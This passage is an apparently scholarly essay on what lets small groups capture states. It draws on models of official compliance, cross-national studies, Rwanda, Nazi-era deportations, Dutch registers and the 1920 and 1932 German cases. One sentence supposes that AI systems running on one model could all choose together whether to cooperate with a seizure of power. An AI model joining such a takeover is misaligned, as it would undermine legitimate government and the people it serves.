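If these models are right, a small group that fills a captured ministry with its own supporters gets more obedience but makes the ministry less competent. The loss grows with the number of people the group has to replace. It needs loyalists only in a few top posts if lower officials follow orders from above, as Weber expected. If those officials judge orders for themselves, the group needs loyalists much further down, and the ministry loses much more competence.

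### How many officials can block an order

The number of officials a group needs is a poor measure of how safe a government is unless one also knows how those officials decide and whether others can do their jobs. The following example is invented.

Suppose a group needs 50 officials to carry out an order, and each refuses 5% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If one decision governs all 50, perhaps because they all follow the same legal adviser, the chance is 95%. If they decide independently but the group can replace up to two refusers in each post, a post stays blocked only when three people in a row refuse, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance. The group then has about a 99% chance of filling all 50 posts with people who comply.

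| Arrangement | Chance that the group gets what it needs |
|---|---|
| 50 independent officials, no replacements | 8% |
| 50 independent officials, one replacement each | 88% |
| 50 independent officials, two replacements each | 99% |
| One decision for all 50 | 95% |
| 5 independent officials, no replacements | 77% |
| 50 independent officials, any 5 of whom the group can do without | 96% |

The average official is equally obedient in every row. A survey that found 95% of officials willing to comply would therefore be consistent with a government that is either very hard or very easy to capture. The group's chance of success also depends on whether officials act independently and whether they can be replaced. If it needed 50 independent and irreplaceable officials, the group could reach a 95% chance of success through obedience alone only if each official refused no more than about once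 in a thousand times.

Centralisation helps the group by reducing the number of people whose cooperation it needs, as the row with five officials shows. Standardised training and procedures help by making officials who refuse easier to replace, which is the risk of having interchangeable officials, as Weber described. If a workforce of AI systems all ran on one model, nearly all of them could make the same choice about whether to cooperate.

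Rulers who counterbalance their armies try to make some armed forces independent of the military by keeping them outside its chain of command. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, a feature on political scientist Erica De Bruin's book, reports the main finding that coups succeed less often against such rulers, though the policy may have drawbacks.

Real officials rarely act as independently as the 8% figure requires. If Singh is right, they watch one another, and their choices can become close to a single shared decision. This may help or hurt the group seizing power, depending on what officials see their colleagues do. An official who refuses can also warn colleagues, alert a court or tell the press, so one early refusal may lead to many more. Replacing that official takes time and does not undo the warning.

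Plotters try to choose people who will comply. If they could find 50 officials who each had only a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them complied would rise from 8% to about 60%. But plotters have to guess who those officials are, and sounding out the wrong person can expose the plot.

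## Cross-national statistics on bureaucracy, centralisation and coups

Formal models can show how many officials a usurper would need, but not how often real officials cooperate. Political scientists have studied this by comparing many countries over long periods. They usually treat each country in each year as one observation, rate its administration, and check whether its government or its democracy fell. Most of these comparisons support the view that a good administration protects a democracy. They are weaker evidence on whether officials would obey a usurper, because a democracy with a good administration could last longer for reasons other than officials refusing orders.

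### Impartial officials and lasting democracies

Andersen and Doucette (2020), in *State First?*, used V-Dem data on 119 countries from 1789 to 2015 to test the old claim that democracy lasts only where a strong state already exists. They separated two qualities that earlier researchers had often treated as one. They defined bureaucratic quality as how rigorously and impartially officials administer the law, and state capacity as the share of its territory that a state effectively controls. These are narrow versions of administrative and coercive capacity, respectively.

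A country counted as a democracy if it held free and fair elections in which at least half of all men could vote. A breakdown was a year in which a democracy stopped meeting that standard. Breakdowns therefore included both a general closing parliament and a president rigging his own re-election.

Andersen and Doucette first tested whether countries with better scores in the year they first became democracies stayed democratic longer than others in the same region. They then tested whether breakdown became less likely within a country after its scores had improved. The table shows their estimates with both qualities and all their controls, including income and oil dependence, in the same model. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the yearly chance of breakdown for a move from the bottom of the scale to the top. The margins are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard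 errors.

| Quality of the state | Score at the first transition | Change since the first transition |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous, impartial officials | −5.9 (± 3.1) | −18.2 (± 10.2) |
| Control of territory | −2.9 (± 6.3) | +0.2 (± 7.1) |

Few democracies differ by close to the whole scale. If one starts a quarter of the scale above another, the estimate implies that its yearly chance of breakdown is about 1.5 percentage points lower. If the worse-run democracy had a 3% chance of breaking down each year (an invented figure), its chance of breaking down within twenty years would be 46%, compared with 26% for the better-run one.

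Andersen and Doucette conclude that territorial control has little consistent effect. The estimates for the first transition don't quite show that impartiality matters more, because the interval for territorial control, about −9 to +3, includes the estimate for impartial officials. The evidence is clearer when each country is compared with itself, with an interval of about −28 to −8 for impartial officials and −7 to +7 for territorial control.

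The results for impartial officials held up when the two researchers left out each region in turn and when they used another definition of democracy. Because the scores date from the year of the first transition, later democratic government cannot have caused them. But something else, such as respected courts or an elite that had already learned to share power, could have produced both impartial officials and a durable democracy.

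To deal with this problem, Andersen and Doucette also used instrumental variables. This method requires an older influence on the state that affects democracy only through the state. They used the rules by which families inherited land before industrialisation as the instrument for impartial officials, and terrain as the instrument for territorial control. The results were similar. The assumption is easy to doubt, though, because inheritance rules also affected how many people owned land, which could have influenced democracy regardless of how impartial officials were.

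### Protection against incumbents but not against coups

Because Andersen and Doucette counted all breakdowns together, they could not tell whether impartial officials protected democracies from their own leaders, from soldiers or from both. Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning (2025) separated breakdowns led by incumbents from those led by others. Their data go back to 1789 and combine V-Dem's ratings with the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which grades countries by how competitive their elections are and who may vote. Kelemen and Knutsen, summarising the study that Knutsen co-wrote, report that high administrative capacity lowered the risk of breakdowns led by incumbents, a result that was statistically significant and survived changes to the model. Neither administrative nor coercive capacity protected democracies against breakdowns led by anyone else. The researchers found no evidence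 that a strong army and firm control of territory help a government fend off a coup, as they had thought they might.

This is consistent with the earlier study. Suppose, using invented figures, that badly run democracies face a 2% yearly chance of a breakdown led by the incumbent and a 2% chance of one led by outsiders, while in well-run democracies the first chance is 0.5% and the second is still 2%. The total falls from about 4% to about 2.5%, so anyone who counts all breakdowns together would find that good administration protects democracy, even though it does nothing against coups.

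Kelemen and Knutsen give the direction and significance of the results but not their size. The estimate for coups could have been close to zero or too imprecise to show a real benefit. These possibilities have very different implications for whether civil servants can be relied on to stop a general from seizing power.

In the statistics, good administration appears to protect more against a seizure of power by an elected president than against one by a general. If this pattern is real, it counts against the simplest version of the argument that rule-following officials stop usurpers, because such officials have a clearer reason to refuse a general than to refuse an elected president.

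A likely reason is that coup plotters need few civil servants at first. Soldiers usually decide the outcome within days, and V-Dem's ratings of public administration don't measure whether soldiers follow rules. An incumbent who weakens democracy step by step needs civil servants for years. Vaccaro's *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding and the Role of State Capacity* lists the manipulation of elections and curbs on independent media among the main features of contemporary backsliding. Officials have to remove names from the electoral register or find a reason to refuse a broadcaster's licence. They can object to each task, and courts and journalists have time to notice.

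Merit recruitment might still deter coups indirectly. Cornell and Lapuente (2014), in *Meritocratic administration and democratic stability*, argue that where parties hand out government jobs, many officials' careers depend on who wins the next election. The government then has a strong reason to do whatever it takes to stay in office and to favour its core supporters. Its opponents may support a military coup to stop it. A government that cannot hire and fire officials at will has less power to treat its opponents unfairly, so they have less to fear from losing an election. On this account, merit recruitment prevents coups because fewer people want one, which does not depend on officials refusing orders.

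The evidence comes from two democracies with politicised administrations, Spain from 1876 to 1936 and Venezuela from 1958 to 1998, and one that kept a merit-based administration, Spain after 1975. These cases illustrate the argument but cannot establish how often it holds. Spain after 1975 was also far richer than Spain in 1936. The Venezuelan period ended when voters elected Hugo Chávez, so it fits the part of the argument about incumbents better than the part about coups. A merit-based administration could still deter coups slightly without the effect showing up in a sample of many countries, because soldiers have many other motives.

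Slater, Smith and Nair connect weak states with coups in *Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown?*. They test the theory that the rich overthrow democracies to avoid redistribution. In data on 139 countries from 1972 to 2007, coups and democratic breakdowns were less common where redistributive taxation was higher, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Authoritarian takeovers also did not systematically reduce redistribution from the rich. They conclude that democracies break down because of weak states rather than class conflict.

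This result bears on efficiency more directly than V-Dem's ratings do, because a government can tax the rich only if it has good records and inspectors who can enforce its demands. If efficient states were easier for plotters to seize, one would expect more coups where taxation was effective, not fewer. But a government that fears a coup may avoid taxing the rich, which would produce the same pattern even if higher taxes did provoke coups. Slater and colleagues also covered a different period from Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning, and they counted military coups as well as democratic breakdowns. A coup that replaces one dictator with another is not a democratic breakdown, so only a count of coups would include it.

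### Why a good administration might protect a democracy

Competent government may also explain the statistics, alongside officials who refuse unlawful orders and opponents who can tolerate losing elections. *Economic Crisis, Bureaucratic Quality and Democratic Breakdown* (2018) examines democracies from 1903 to 2010, including during the Great Depression. Economic crises make democracies more likely to break down, but in the paper's statistical analysis, which compares countries with themselves over time, this effect was smaller where the bureaucracy was better. Good bureaucracies did not prevent or shorten crises, but democracies with good bureaucracies had less unrest during them, probably because officials gave better advice and distributed help more fairly.

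The study contrasts South Korea with Ecuador. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, South Korean officials recruited on merit warned President Kim Dae-jung about insolvent banks and advised him to have a public company buy their bad assets. Ecuador's politicised administration handled its banking crisis badly. Hyperinflation and poverty followed, and an indigenous organisation took up the grievances. In early 2000, junior officers used the unrest to justify overthrowing the president.

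The outcome in neither country depended on an official refusing an unlawful order. Ecuador would have been safer with officials who understood banking, even if they would have obeyed anyone. An efficient and completely obedient administration could therefore make coups rarer by keeping people fed and employed, but still serve anyone who did seize power. Such an administration would look entirely protective in the statistics on breakdown.

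Replacing officials with equally competent but more compliant ones would remove the protection if officials' refusal to cooperate explains the results. If competence explains them, most of the protection would remain, at least until someone tried to take over.

### Capacity in autocracies

In an autocracy, the ruler has already captured the state. Andersson and Teorell (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword*, studied 47 autocracies between 1800 and 2012. Rulers of stronger states stayed in office longer, but their regimes were more likely to become democracies.

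Their explanation is that a strong state makes it harder for rivals within the elite to remove a ruler by force. Rivals who expect a violent attempt to fail may support democracy instead, because they have a better chance of winning an election than a fight. A ruler can therefore stay in office longer by building up the state, but doing so makes the autocracy itself less durable.

Strong states seem to prevent the forcible removal of leaders in these autocracies, whereas Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning found no protection against outsiders in democracies. The two studies differ in their samples and measures, so the contrast may mean little. It could also arise because autocrats can use the state to watch their rivals in ways that are usually illegal in a democracy. If so, a strong state protects whoever is in charge, whether or not they have a right to rule.

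van Ham and Seim (2017), in *State Capacity, Incumbent Turnover and Democratic Change in Authoritarian Elections*, found something similar in 460 elections held by 110 authoritarian regimes. Incumbents lost less often where the state was more capable, but when one did lose, democratic change was more likely to follow. A capable state can help a ruler manipulate an election in every district. It can also give a newly elected government the means to carry out its promises.

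According to these findings, state capacity helps a ruler or small group become entrenched in power, but it also makes it more likely that democracy will eventually replace the regime. A few decades of personal rule can do enormous damage, and neither study shows that democracy will come soon enough to help those living under the regime.

It is also hard to tell whether the state itself is responsible. Hanson (2018), in *Institutional Underpinnings of Autocratic Power*, points out that state capacity can be difficult to separate from the way a regime organises itself. If a ruling party appoints every district official, the state may look capable because the party is disciplined. If a usurper then dissolved the party, the administration he had captured might stop working.

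### Strong states after capture

An incumbent who gains control of a capable democratic state might use its capacity to undermine democracy. Its tax inspectors could audit opposition newspapers, and its police could reach activists in every town. On this view, a capable state protects democracy only while its officials remain independent, and once they lose that independence it does more damage than a weak state could.

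If this idea is right, coercive capacity should lower the risk of breakdown where officials are impartial and raise it where they are partisan. Andersen and Doucette tested for a statistical interaction of this kind between territorial control and impartial officials and found no robust result, either for scores at the first transition or for later changes.

That is fairly weak evidence against the idea. Territorial control is a poor measure of what an incumbent could do with a captured tax office, since nearly every established democracy controls most of its land. The data also end in 2015, and because they cover all breakdowns since the French Revolution, a danger specific to modern, incumbent-led takeovers could fail to show up in the average.

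A government that takes control of its civil service may make it less capable, so efficient but captured democracies may be rare. Li writes in *How Personalist Parties Undermine State Capacity in Democracies* that the party of Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, attacked the state bureaucracy even before the failed coup of 2016 because the bureaucracy threatened his hold on power. This damage limits what the captured state can do, but perhaps not enough, because harassing a few hundred opponents requires much less skill than running a pension system.

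Li adds that in 1997, before Erdoğan's party existed, Turkey's largely secular state orchestrated the fall of a government led by an Islamic party. Officials who are independent of politicians are therefore not always loyal to elected governments. They may have political aims of their own, which a rating of their independence would not show.

### Soldiers, rival forces and the capital

Statistics on the armed forces relate more directly to what happens during a coup. Choulis and colleagues studied 6,153 country-years from 1979 to 2019, of which 155 (2.5%) contained a coup attempt. They found fewer attempts against governments with more mechanised armies. With income, military spending and other factors held constant, the odds of an attempt in a full democracy were about half those in an autocracy, though the margin of error is wide. Regimes in between did not differ clearly from autocracies.

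Choulis and colleagues' discussion may help explain why Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning found no benefit from coercive capacity, which they measured partly by military personnel per capita. Choulis and colleagues note that a country can increase its military power while reducing its number of soldiers, by buying armoured vehicles. They also cite an argument that large armies make coups harder because plotters have more people to recruit and coordinate. The number of soldiers therefore reflects both the strength that might defeat a coup and the difficulty of organising one.

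Professional training does not reliably prevent coups either. It may keep soldiers out of politics, but Choulis and colleagues cite research that found more coups in countries with military academies. An academy may teach future officers to obey the constitution. It also introduces them to one another, which helps anyone who later plots a coup find accomplices they trust.

A military unit's distance from the capital also affects how much of a threat it poses. Choulis and colleagues observe that armies usually keep tank units outside the capital because they need space for storage and exercises. Plotters who want to use the tanks must move them in columns along roads where others can see and block them. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, civilians stopped many tanks from leaving their bases. This suggests that in a centralised state, a small guard near the palace may be more dangerous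 than a much larger force that has to travel for several hours.

Many rulers guard against coups by counterbalancing, which means putting the force near the palace and the force outside the city under different commanders. Erica De Bruin finds that coups succeed less often against such rulers, but this does not settle whether counterbalancing makes them safer, because it may also change the number of attempts. In an invented example, counterbalancing lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from 50% to 30%, but angers the army enough to raise the yearly chance of an attempt from 4% to 6%. The ruler's yearly chance of losing power would then fall only from 2% to 1.8%, and the country would suffer more fighting. Choulis and colleagues also point out that dividing an army makes it less effective in war.

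Evidence on counterbalancing cannot show whether a centralised administration is easier to capture, because counterbalancing divides command over soldiers rather than civil servants. The measures of state capacity in the studies above don't show this either, because a state that controls all its territory may run everything from one ministry or leave most decisions to its provinces.

A comparison of federations with unitary states would be hard to interpret. There are only about two dozen federations, and they include some of the largest and richest countries in the world. Some, like the Soviet Union, were federal on paper but controlled by one party. Coups can also change the structure of the state. Nigeria was a federation when soldiers overthrew its government in January 1966. Its new military ruler abolished the regions by decree that May, a second coup removed him in July, and his successor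 soon restored the federation. Classifying Nigeria as either federal or unitary for the whole year would therefore be wrong for one of the two coups.

### What the ratings leave mixed together

V-Dem's indicator of rigorous and impartial administration cannot distinguish scrupulous officials from efficient ones. The study of economic crises relies on this indicator, although the study's theory involves competence, efficiency and autonomy. The study acknowledges that these three traits tend to occur together and probably all work at once.

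Combining efficiency and impartiality in one score matters because the two sides of the argument about capture make opposite predictions about efficiency. One country's officials might work fast and do whatever the president wants, while another's work slowly but refuse unlawful orders. If experts gave both countries a middling score, a researcher would treat them as equally capable, although a usurper would much prefer the first. If efficiency increased the risk of capture and impartiality reduced it by more, the combined score would still appear protective.

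Researchers can in principle separate competence from impartiality. *On mechanisms of meritocratic recruitment* treats them as independent ways in which merit recruitment improves a country's development. Competence helps a government carry out its decisions, while impartiality stops those in power from abusing the state's resources. Research on coups that separated them would reveal much more than another study of the combined rating. Interwar Finland, Czechoslovakia and Germany provide some material for such research, since all three had merit-based administrations but their democracies had different fates.

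Hanson writes that good indicators of the separate dimensions of state capacity are sorely lacking. Vaccaro argues in a doctoral thesis that researchers created most of the current measures for other purposes. Hindsight may also bias historical ratings, because an expert who rates the officials of the 1920s knows which democracies survived the 1930s and may unintentionally rate the officials of those countries as more impartial.

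Cause and effect are also difficult to separate. A successful coup often damages the administration, because the new rulers dismiss officials they distrust and give their posts to supporters. A country that has had several coups may have a poor administration because of them. Slow takeovers have the same effect. Rutgers University's School of Public Affairs and Administration (Rutgers SPAA, 2026) reports that democratic decline erodes the professional civil service.

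Andersen and Doucette's estimate of 18.2 percentage points, which comes from comparing each country with itself over time, could be too high. They used scores from one year before each outcome, but an incumbent may start replacing officials several years before democracy formally breaks down. The falling score would then be an early sign of the takeover rather than its cause. Their smaller estimate avoids this problem because it uses scores from the first transition. The gap between the two estimates doesn't measure the size of the bias, though, because the smaller one compares different countries with each other.

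Democracy can also affect administrative capacity. *Democracy and State Capacity* (2008) found that the effect was negative at low levels of democracy, absent at middling levels and strongly positive at high levels. Strongly authoritarian states can sometimes control their officials from above, while highly democratic states can also control them from below, through voters and a free press. Long-lasting democracies may therefore have good administrations partly because they have lasted.

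That study allowed for a curve, but it examined the effect of democracy on capacity. Luttwak's argument requires a curve in the other direction, with the risk of a coup rising and then falling as administrations develop. The main estimates in *State First?* use a straight line, which could hide such a curve. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate Luttwak's argument, the share of officials who comply with a usurper goes from 10% to 72% and then to 19%. A straight line fitted to those three points rises by only 4.5 percentage points at each step. A researcher who fitted a line to real data with the same shape might conclude that administrative development hardly affects the risk of a coup.

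Restricting the sample to democracies also excludes most states whose officials are the ruler's personal servants, because such states rarely hold free elections. Most of the remaining states are in the middle or at the advanced end of Luttwak's range, where both his argument and the claim that capacity always protects predict that risk falls as capacity rises. A fair test would have to include autocracies, count attempted coups as well as successful ones, and rate how well officials carry out orders separately from how readily they question them.

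## Historical data on what obedient administrations carried out

Economic historians have studied what a strong state does when its leaders misuse it by comparing neighbouring places with different histories of government. They look at how people and offices in each place responded when a national government ordered something terrible. These places had the same national government at the time, so the comparison can show how much more that government got from some places than from others once it was in power, but it cannot explain how the government gained control.

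### Long rule and violence in Rwanda

Rwanda's first state, the Nyiginya kingdom, expanded from a small area in the centre of the country between 1700 and 1897. *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda* (Heldring, 2019) uses this slow expansion to test whether long rule by a central state makes people more obedient. Heldring worked out when the kingdom annexed each of 50 districts, counted the years from then until colonisation, and compared those figures with violence in 1994, when hardliners in the government organised the murder of between 500,000 and 1,000,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority.

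He measures violence as the share of the local population whom community courts later prosecuted for organising the genocide, killing or trying to kill. This share averaged about 8%. Across 1,449 localities, an extra century under the kingdom was associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points.

Heldring's main claim, that an extra century under the kingdom doubled the violence, comes from a second estimate. Places that the kingdom conquered early might already have been different, so he used distance from Nyanza, an early capital, as an instrument for the date of annexation, assuming that distance affected the violence only through that date. The estimate rises to 8 points, but the 95% interval is roughly 3 to 13, so the true effect could be much smaller than a doubling.

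If people in these places were more obedient, they should also have been more peaceful when the government wanted peace. Between 1990 and 1993 the government fought an invading rebel army, and from 1995 to 2000 its successor fought those who had carried out the genocide. Heldring estimates that an extra century of the kingdom's rule reduced the number of violent events across both periods by 37%. The effect was weaker after the genocide than before it, and the abstract of the published article, Heldring (2021), mentions only the earlier period.

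This reversal is the best evidence for obedience, because a place that was simply more violent would have been more violent throughout. Geography could also explain the reversal. The rebels invaded from the north, while the killing in 1994 was concentrated in the south and west, and the kingdom's heartland was in the south. Heldring's results held up when he controlled for province, distance to the border and the Tutsi share of the population, but these controls may not capture everything that changed in 1994.

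He also ran an experiment in 21 villages near a river that had been the kingdom's border for most of the eighteenth century. Each of 420 participants sat alone with thirty pairs of coins and flipped an extra coin for each pair. If it landed heads, they were supposed to put one coin from the pair into an envelope as a tax for the government. If it landed tails, they could keep both. Nobody could check the flips, but honest participants would pay about fifteen coins on average. On the side of the river that joined the kingdom later, people paid about ten. On the side that had belonged to it longer, they paid roughly one more.

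About a tenth of the participants now lived across the old border from where they had grown up. Where people grew up predicted their payments better than where they lived, which suggests they had learned a norm as children and kept it when they moved. That conclusion depends on only about 44 people. Heldring found no difference in local governments' services or spending, so he attributes the effect to citizens' norms rather than better administration.

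People took part in the Rwandan genocide for reasons besides a norm of obedience. Local officials and their helpers called the men together each morning, named the day's targets and fined those who stayed away. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 209 imprisoned perpetrators, and 45% gave reasons that he classed as either obedience or coercion by other Hutu. Many said that killing was "the law". The same word in Kinyarwanda means a law and an order, so Heldring does not try to separate obedience to rules from obedience to whoever is in charge. The argument that rule-following officials will stop a usurper depends on that distinction.

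The kingdom's rule seemed to affect killing mainly where the mayor belonged to the ruling party. Some opposition mayors resisted the genocide, which suggests that local officials could obstruct it even where people were used to obeying. But Heldring had too few opposition districts to establish that the effect differed by the mayor's party.

The Rwandan kingdom was far from Weber's model of a bureaucracy. It had no writing or money, and it collected taxes through the heads of kinship groups. *Problematizing state capacity* uses Rwanda to criticise definitions of capacity that focus on taxation and bureaucracy, since a government that could organise so many murders so quickly was clearly capable. Hintjens, in *Explaining the 1994 genocide in Rwanda*, describes the genocide as a last-ditch attempt by an unpopular government to keep power. If so, a small group used the obedience it had inherited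 to try to entrench itself. It failed because the rebels captured the capital about a hundred days later.

### The opposite result in the Kuba Kingdom

In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) used a similar game in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and found the reverse. They studied descendants of people who had lived inside or just outside the Kuba Kingdom, which was founded in the early seventeenth century and had a professional bureaucracy, taxes, police, and courts with juries.

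The full sample contained 80 people of Kuba ancestry and 419 others. The cleanest comparison was between 61 Kuba and 44 Lele, whose ancestors had migrated together before rivers separated the Kuba, inside the kingdom, from the Lele, outside it. In every sample, the Kuba broke the rules of the game more often. They also stole more in a second experiment, in which participants divided money in private.

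Lowes and colleagues think effective courts and police gave parents less reason to teach their children to be honest, because the state would make the children behave anyway. In line with this, Kuba parents rated obedience and rule-following as less important to teach than other parents did, but did not differ in how they rated imagination. The researchers caution that they studied only one state and could not separate the effects of its courts, police and taxes.

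Heldring argues that the two kingdoms had opposite effects because they enforced their demands differently. The Kuba kingdom relied on laws and courts, which displaced social norms, while the Nyiginya kingdom had no such institutions, so it had to strengthen norms instead. His explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing both results, and two kingdoms are too few to test it.

The games may also have measured different things. Heldring told participants that the money was a tax for the Rwandan government. Rwanda's borders largely match those of the old kingdom, so a habit of obeying the kingdom could have passed to its successor. The Kuba Kingdom became part of a much larger country, and the game there did not involve a tax. Long rule by a strong state could therefore make people more deferential to their government without making them more honest in general.

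If people obey out of habit, a group that took over the state would have their cooperation even in villages it could not watch. If they obey mainly because they fear punishment by the courts and police, the group would have to keep both working, and compliance could quickly disappear where they stopped. Neither game included two rival governments, so neither shows whom the participants would have obeyed during a coup.

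### German municipalities and the deportations

Heldring's research on Germany is about government offices rather than citizens' norms. *The Cost of State-Building* (Heldring, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compares places on either side of Prussia's old border. He presented an earlier version as *Bureaucracy as a Tool for Politicians* (2023). Prussia, which unified Germany in 1871, had a more bureaucratic state than its neighbours. From 1808 it also gave its towns wide powers to run their own affairs, while Bavarian towns needed approval even to hire staff. The local efficiency Heldring studies therefore came partly from decentralisation.

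He compared municipalities within 50 kilometres of the border, which should have been similar except for their administrative history. The two sides had similar Jewish populations before the war and had voted for the Nazis at similar rates. After controlling for the number of Jews living in each municipality in 1939, he estimates that a municipality on the Prussian side deported 126 Jews between 1941 and 1945, compared with 88 on the other side. The exact difference is about 45%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 76%, but he reports it as 37% because he uses a common approximation for logarithms.

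Heldring also matched deportations to the trains that carried people to ghettos and camps in the east. When the same train stopped on both sides of the old border, the Prussian municipalities deported more people than the others, after he controlled for the number of Jews still living in each place. Differences between trains or their guards cannot explain this gap.

Municipal offices had a lot to do before a train deporting Jews left. In Leipzig in January 1942, the mayor met the heads of the police, finance and labour offices. The city provided a school as an assembly point and later made its trams available. Officials added names they thought were missing from the deportation list and removed the names of people they believed had died. This was ordinary record-keeping and transport work, which the city already knew how to do. Individual officials could still obstruct it. Friedrich Lehmann,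 who ran Frankfurt's finance department, got Jews taken off transports and hid a woman in his house.

Before 1933, Nazi thugs attacked Jews without the help of local government, and Heldring found no clear difference in the number of attacks between Prussian and other municipalities. Prussian municipalities did collect more tax per person and provide better public services, both before and after the Nazis took power. Heldring concludes that the Nazis took over an efficient administration and gave it a new purpose.

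He considered whether the Prussian side might have been more obedient. Adding data on treason trials and ordinary crime did not change the result, but neither is a good measure of how officials responded to orders. Most officials on both sides seem to have complied, so the study mainly measures how much more damage an efficient office did than a less efficient one. It cannot show how many officials would have refused in a different kind of state. The officials of 1941 were also those left after the purge that followed the 1933 civil service law.

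Heldring points out that the Nazis took care to make each repressive measure legal under German law before carrying it out. He leaves open what officials would have done if the orders had been illegal. The deportations show that officials who follow the rules are no protection against a government that can rewrite them, but they are not evidence that the same officials would have obeyed a general with no legal claim to office.

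The difference between the two sides was concentrated where the Nazis had won more votes in 1933, where regional party leaders had deported people early, and in municipalities with more tenured officials. The tenure result is discouraging because tenure is supposed to let officials refuse improper orders without losing their jobs. But it comes from splitting the sample in two, and tenured officials may have differed from others in many ways.

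One of Heldring's checks also needs a better explanation. He tested whether municipalities were unusually bunched on one side of the border, which can be a sign that people had moved across it. He took a p-value of 0.005 as evidence against bunching, but such a low value normally indicates bunching. The cause could be harmless, such as smaller administrative units on one side, and his separate migration data show no difference.

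### The Dutch population registers

Weber thought an occupier needed to change only the top officials, and the German occupation of the Netherlands came close to testing this. When Germany invaded in May 1940, the queen and her ministers fled to London, but the most senior civil servants stayed and ran the ministries under a German commissioner. Dutch municipalities kept detailed registers of their residents, including addresses and religion. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register separately, and nearly all did. Jacob Lentz, the official in charge of the national registration system, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge.

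About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with roughly 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Many writers have attributed much of the difference to the quality of the Dutch registers. The registers helped the police find people who were still living at home. French censuses, by contrast, had not asked about religion since the 1870s.

But the three countries also differed in how Germany ruled them. The Netherlands had a civilian Nazi administration in which the SS was powerful, while the army governed Belgium, and German troops did not occupy southern France until November 1942. The lack of a religious census gave Jews in France only limited protection, because the Paris police made their own card index of Jews in 1940 and used it to arrest about 13,000 people in two days in July 1942. An administration without such a list can make one fairly quickly if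 its officials cooperate.

Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes found that Jews' chances of survival varied greatly between Dutch municipalities, although all of them kept population registers. Croes argued that part of the variation came from how aggressively the local security police hunted for Jews in hiding. Robert Braun found that Jews were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near a church of a local religious minority, such as a Catholic church in a mostly Protestant area. He thinks these congregations were better at organising secret rescues because their members were committed to one another and somewhat separate from their neighbours.

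The registers were much the same everywhere, so they could have raised the number of deaths across the whole country without causing these local differences. The differences suggest that good records mattered most at the start. Once a family had left its registered address, its survival depended much more on whether people would hide it and how hard the police searched.

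## Case histories of sudden seizures and the officials who obeyed or refused

Officials in a coup have to act while control of the state is still in dispute, unlike the municipal clerks who compiled deportation lists for a regime that already controlled it. Germany offers the most useful pair of cases, because within twelve years officials in Berlin faced one attempted takeover by force and another by presidential decree.

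### Berlin, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch began as a dispute about disbanding troops. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, and the government ordered a naval brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 volunteers to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around Berlin, told the brigade to march on the capital instead. His ally Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian official, would become chancellor. When the defence minister asked his senior commanders to defend the government buildings, nearly all refused. The cabinet fled before dawn on 13 March.

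Arnold Brecht, a senior official in the Chancellery, stayed behind for a few hours. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), he recalls putting the office's metal stamps in his overcoat because he remembered how bare the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without them. One of Kapp's men asked whether he would work for the new chancellor. Brecht said that he knew only Chancellor Bauer and had sworn an oath to the constitution. The man replied that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the Kaiser, yet had gone on to work for the revolution's leader, Friedrich Ebert. Brecht answered that the outgoing chancellor had told officials to work for Ebert in 1918, but nobody had told him to work for Kapp.

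Kapp made the same comparison. According to an eyewitness quoted by Tagesspiegel (2020), the Chancellery's most senior official asked him by what right he was taking power, and Kapp cited the right of 9 November 1918, the day of the revolution. He had a point, because the 1918 handover had also broken the rules. Under the imperial constitution, only the Kaiser could appoint a chancellor. Brecht's rule was therefore looser than strict legality, since he would obey a new government if the last superior he recognised told him to. The cabinet's escape mattered because captured ministers could not have kept issuing orders.

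Kapp also needed money, but the central bank refused to pay him, according to German History in Documents and Images. Its staff wanted the signature of an authorised official. The under-secretaries in the ministries had all declined to sign, and the cashier would not accept Kapp's own signature. A handful of people whom Kapp could not easily replace kept him from getting the money while his troops held the city.

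Most of the administration in the eastern provinces followed Kapp, and many senior officials elsewhere sympathised with him and waited to see who would win. These officials served under the same constitution as Brecht and had much the same training, so the putsch's illegality cannot have been enough to make every official oppose it.

The Social Democratic ministers had called a general strike, and as many as twelve million people joined it. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity. Kapp gave up on 17 March. Brecht attributes the collapse equally to the plotters' poor preparation, the workers and the loyalty of most of the ministries' top officials. He was one of those officials and was writing 46 years later, so he may have given them too much credit. He and his colleagues refused on the first morning, before the strike had begun, so the strike does not explain their refusal. But nobody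 can tell whether their refusal would have been enough without the strike.

### Prussia, July 1932

Prussia was by far the largest German state, and a coalition led by the Social Democrats had governed it for most of the republic's life. The coalition lost its majority in April 1932 but stayed on as a caretaker because the new parliament could not agree on a successor. On 14 July President Paul von Hindenburg signed an undated emergency decree that allowed the national chancellor, Franz von Papen, to take over the Prussian government. Papen used it six days later, claiming that Prussia could no longer keep order in the streets.

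Hardly anyone resisted when Papen removed the Prussian government. He summoned its ministers and told them of his decision. Carl Severing, the interior minister, had 90,000 police under him and said he would yield only to force. That afternoon a police chief Papen had just appointed arrived with two officers, and Severing left his office with them. The army detained the heads of the Berlin police and released them the next day, after they promised in writing to perform no more official acts.

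The Prussian government went to court, represented mainly by Brecht, who was by then a Prussian official. Five days after the takeover, the court refused to suspend the decree. In October it ruled that Prussia had not failed in its duties to the nation, but that the president could temporarily transfer Prussia's powers to restore order. Meanwhile, Papen had begun replacing republican officials and police chiefs with conservatives.

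| | March 1920 | July 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the orders | A general and a provincial official | The chancellor, using a presidential decree |
| Legal claim | None under the constitution | Emergency powers, disputed in court |
| Response of the displaced ministers | Fled, kept governing and called a strike | Protested, left office and sued |
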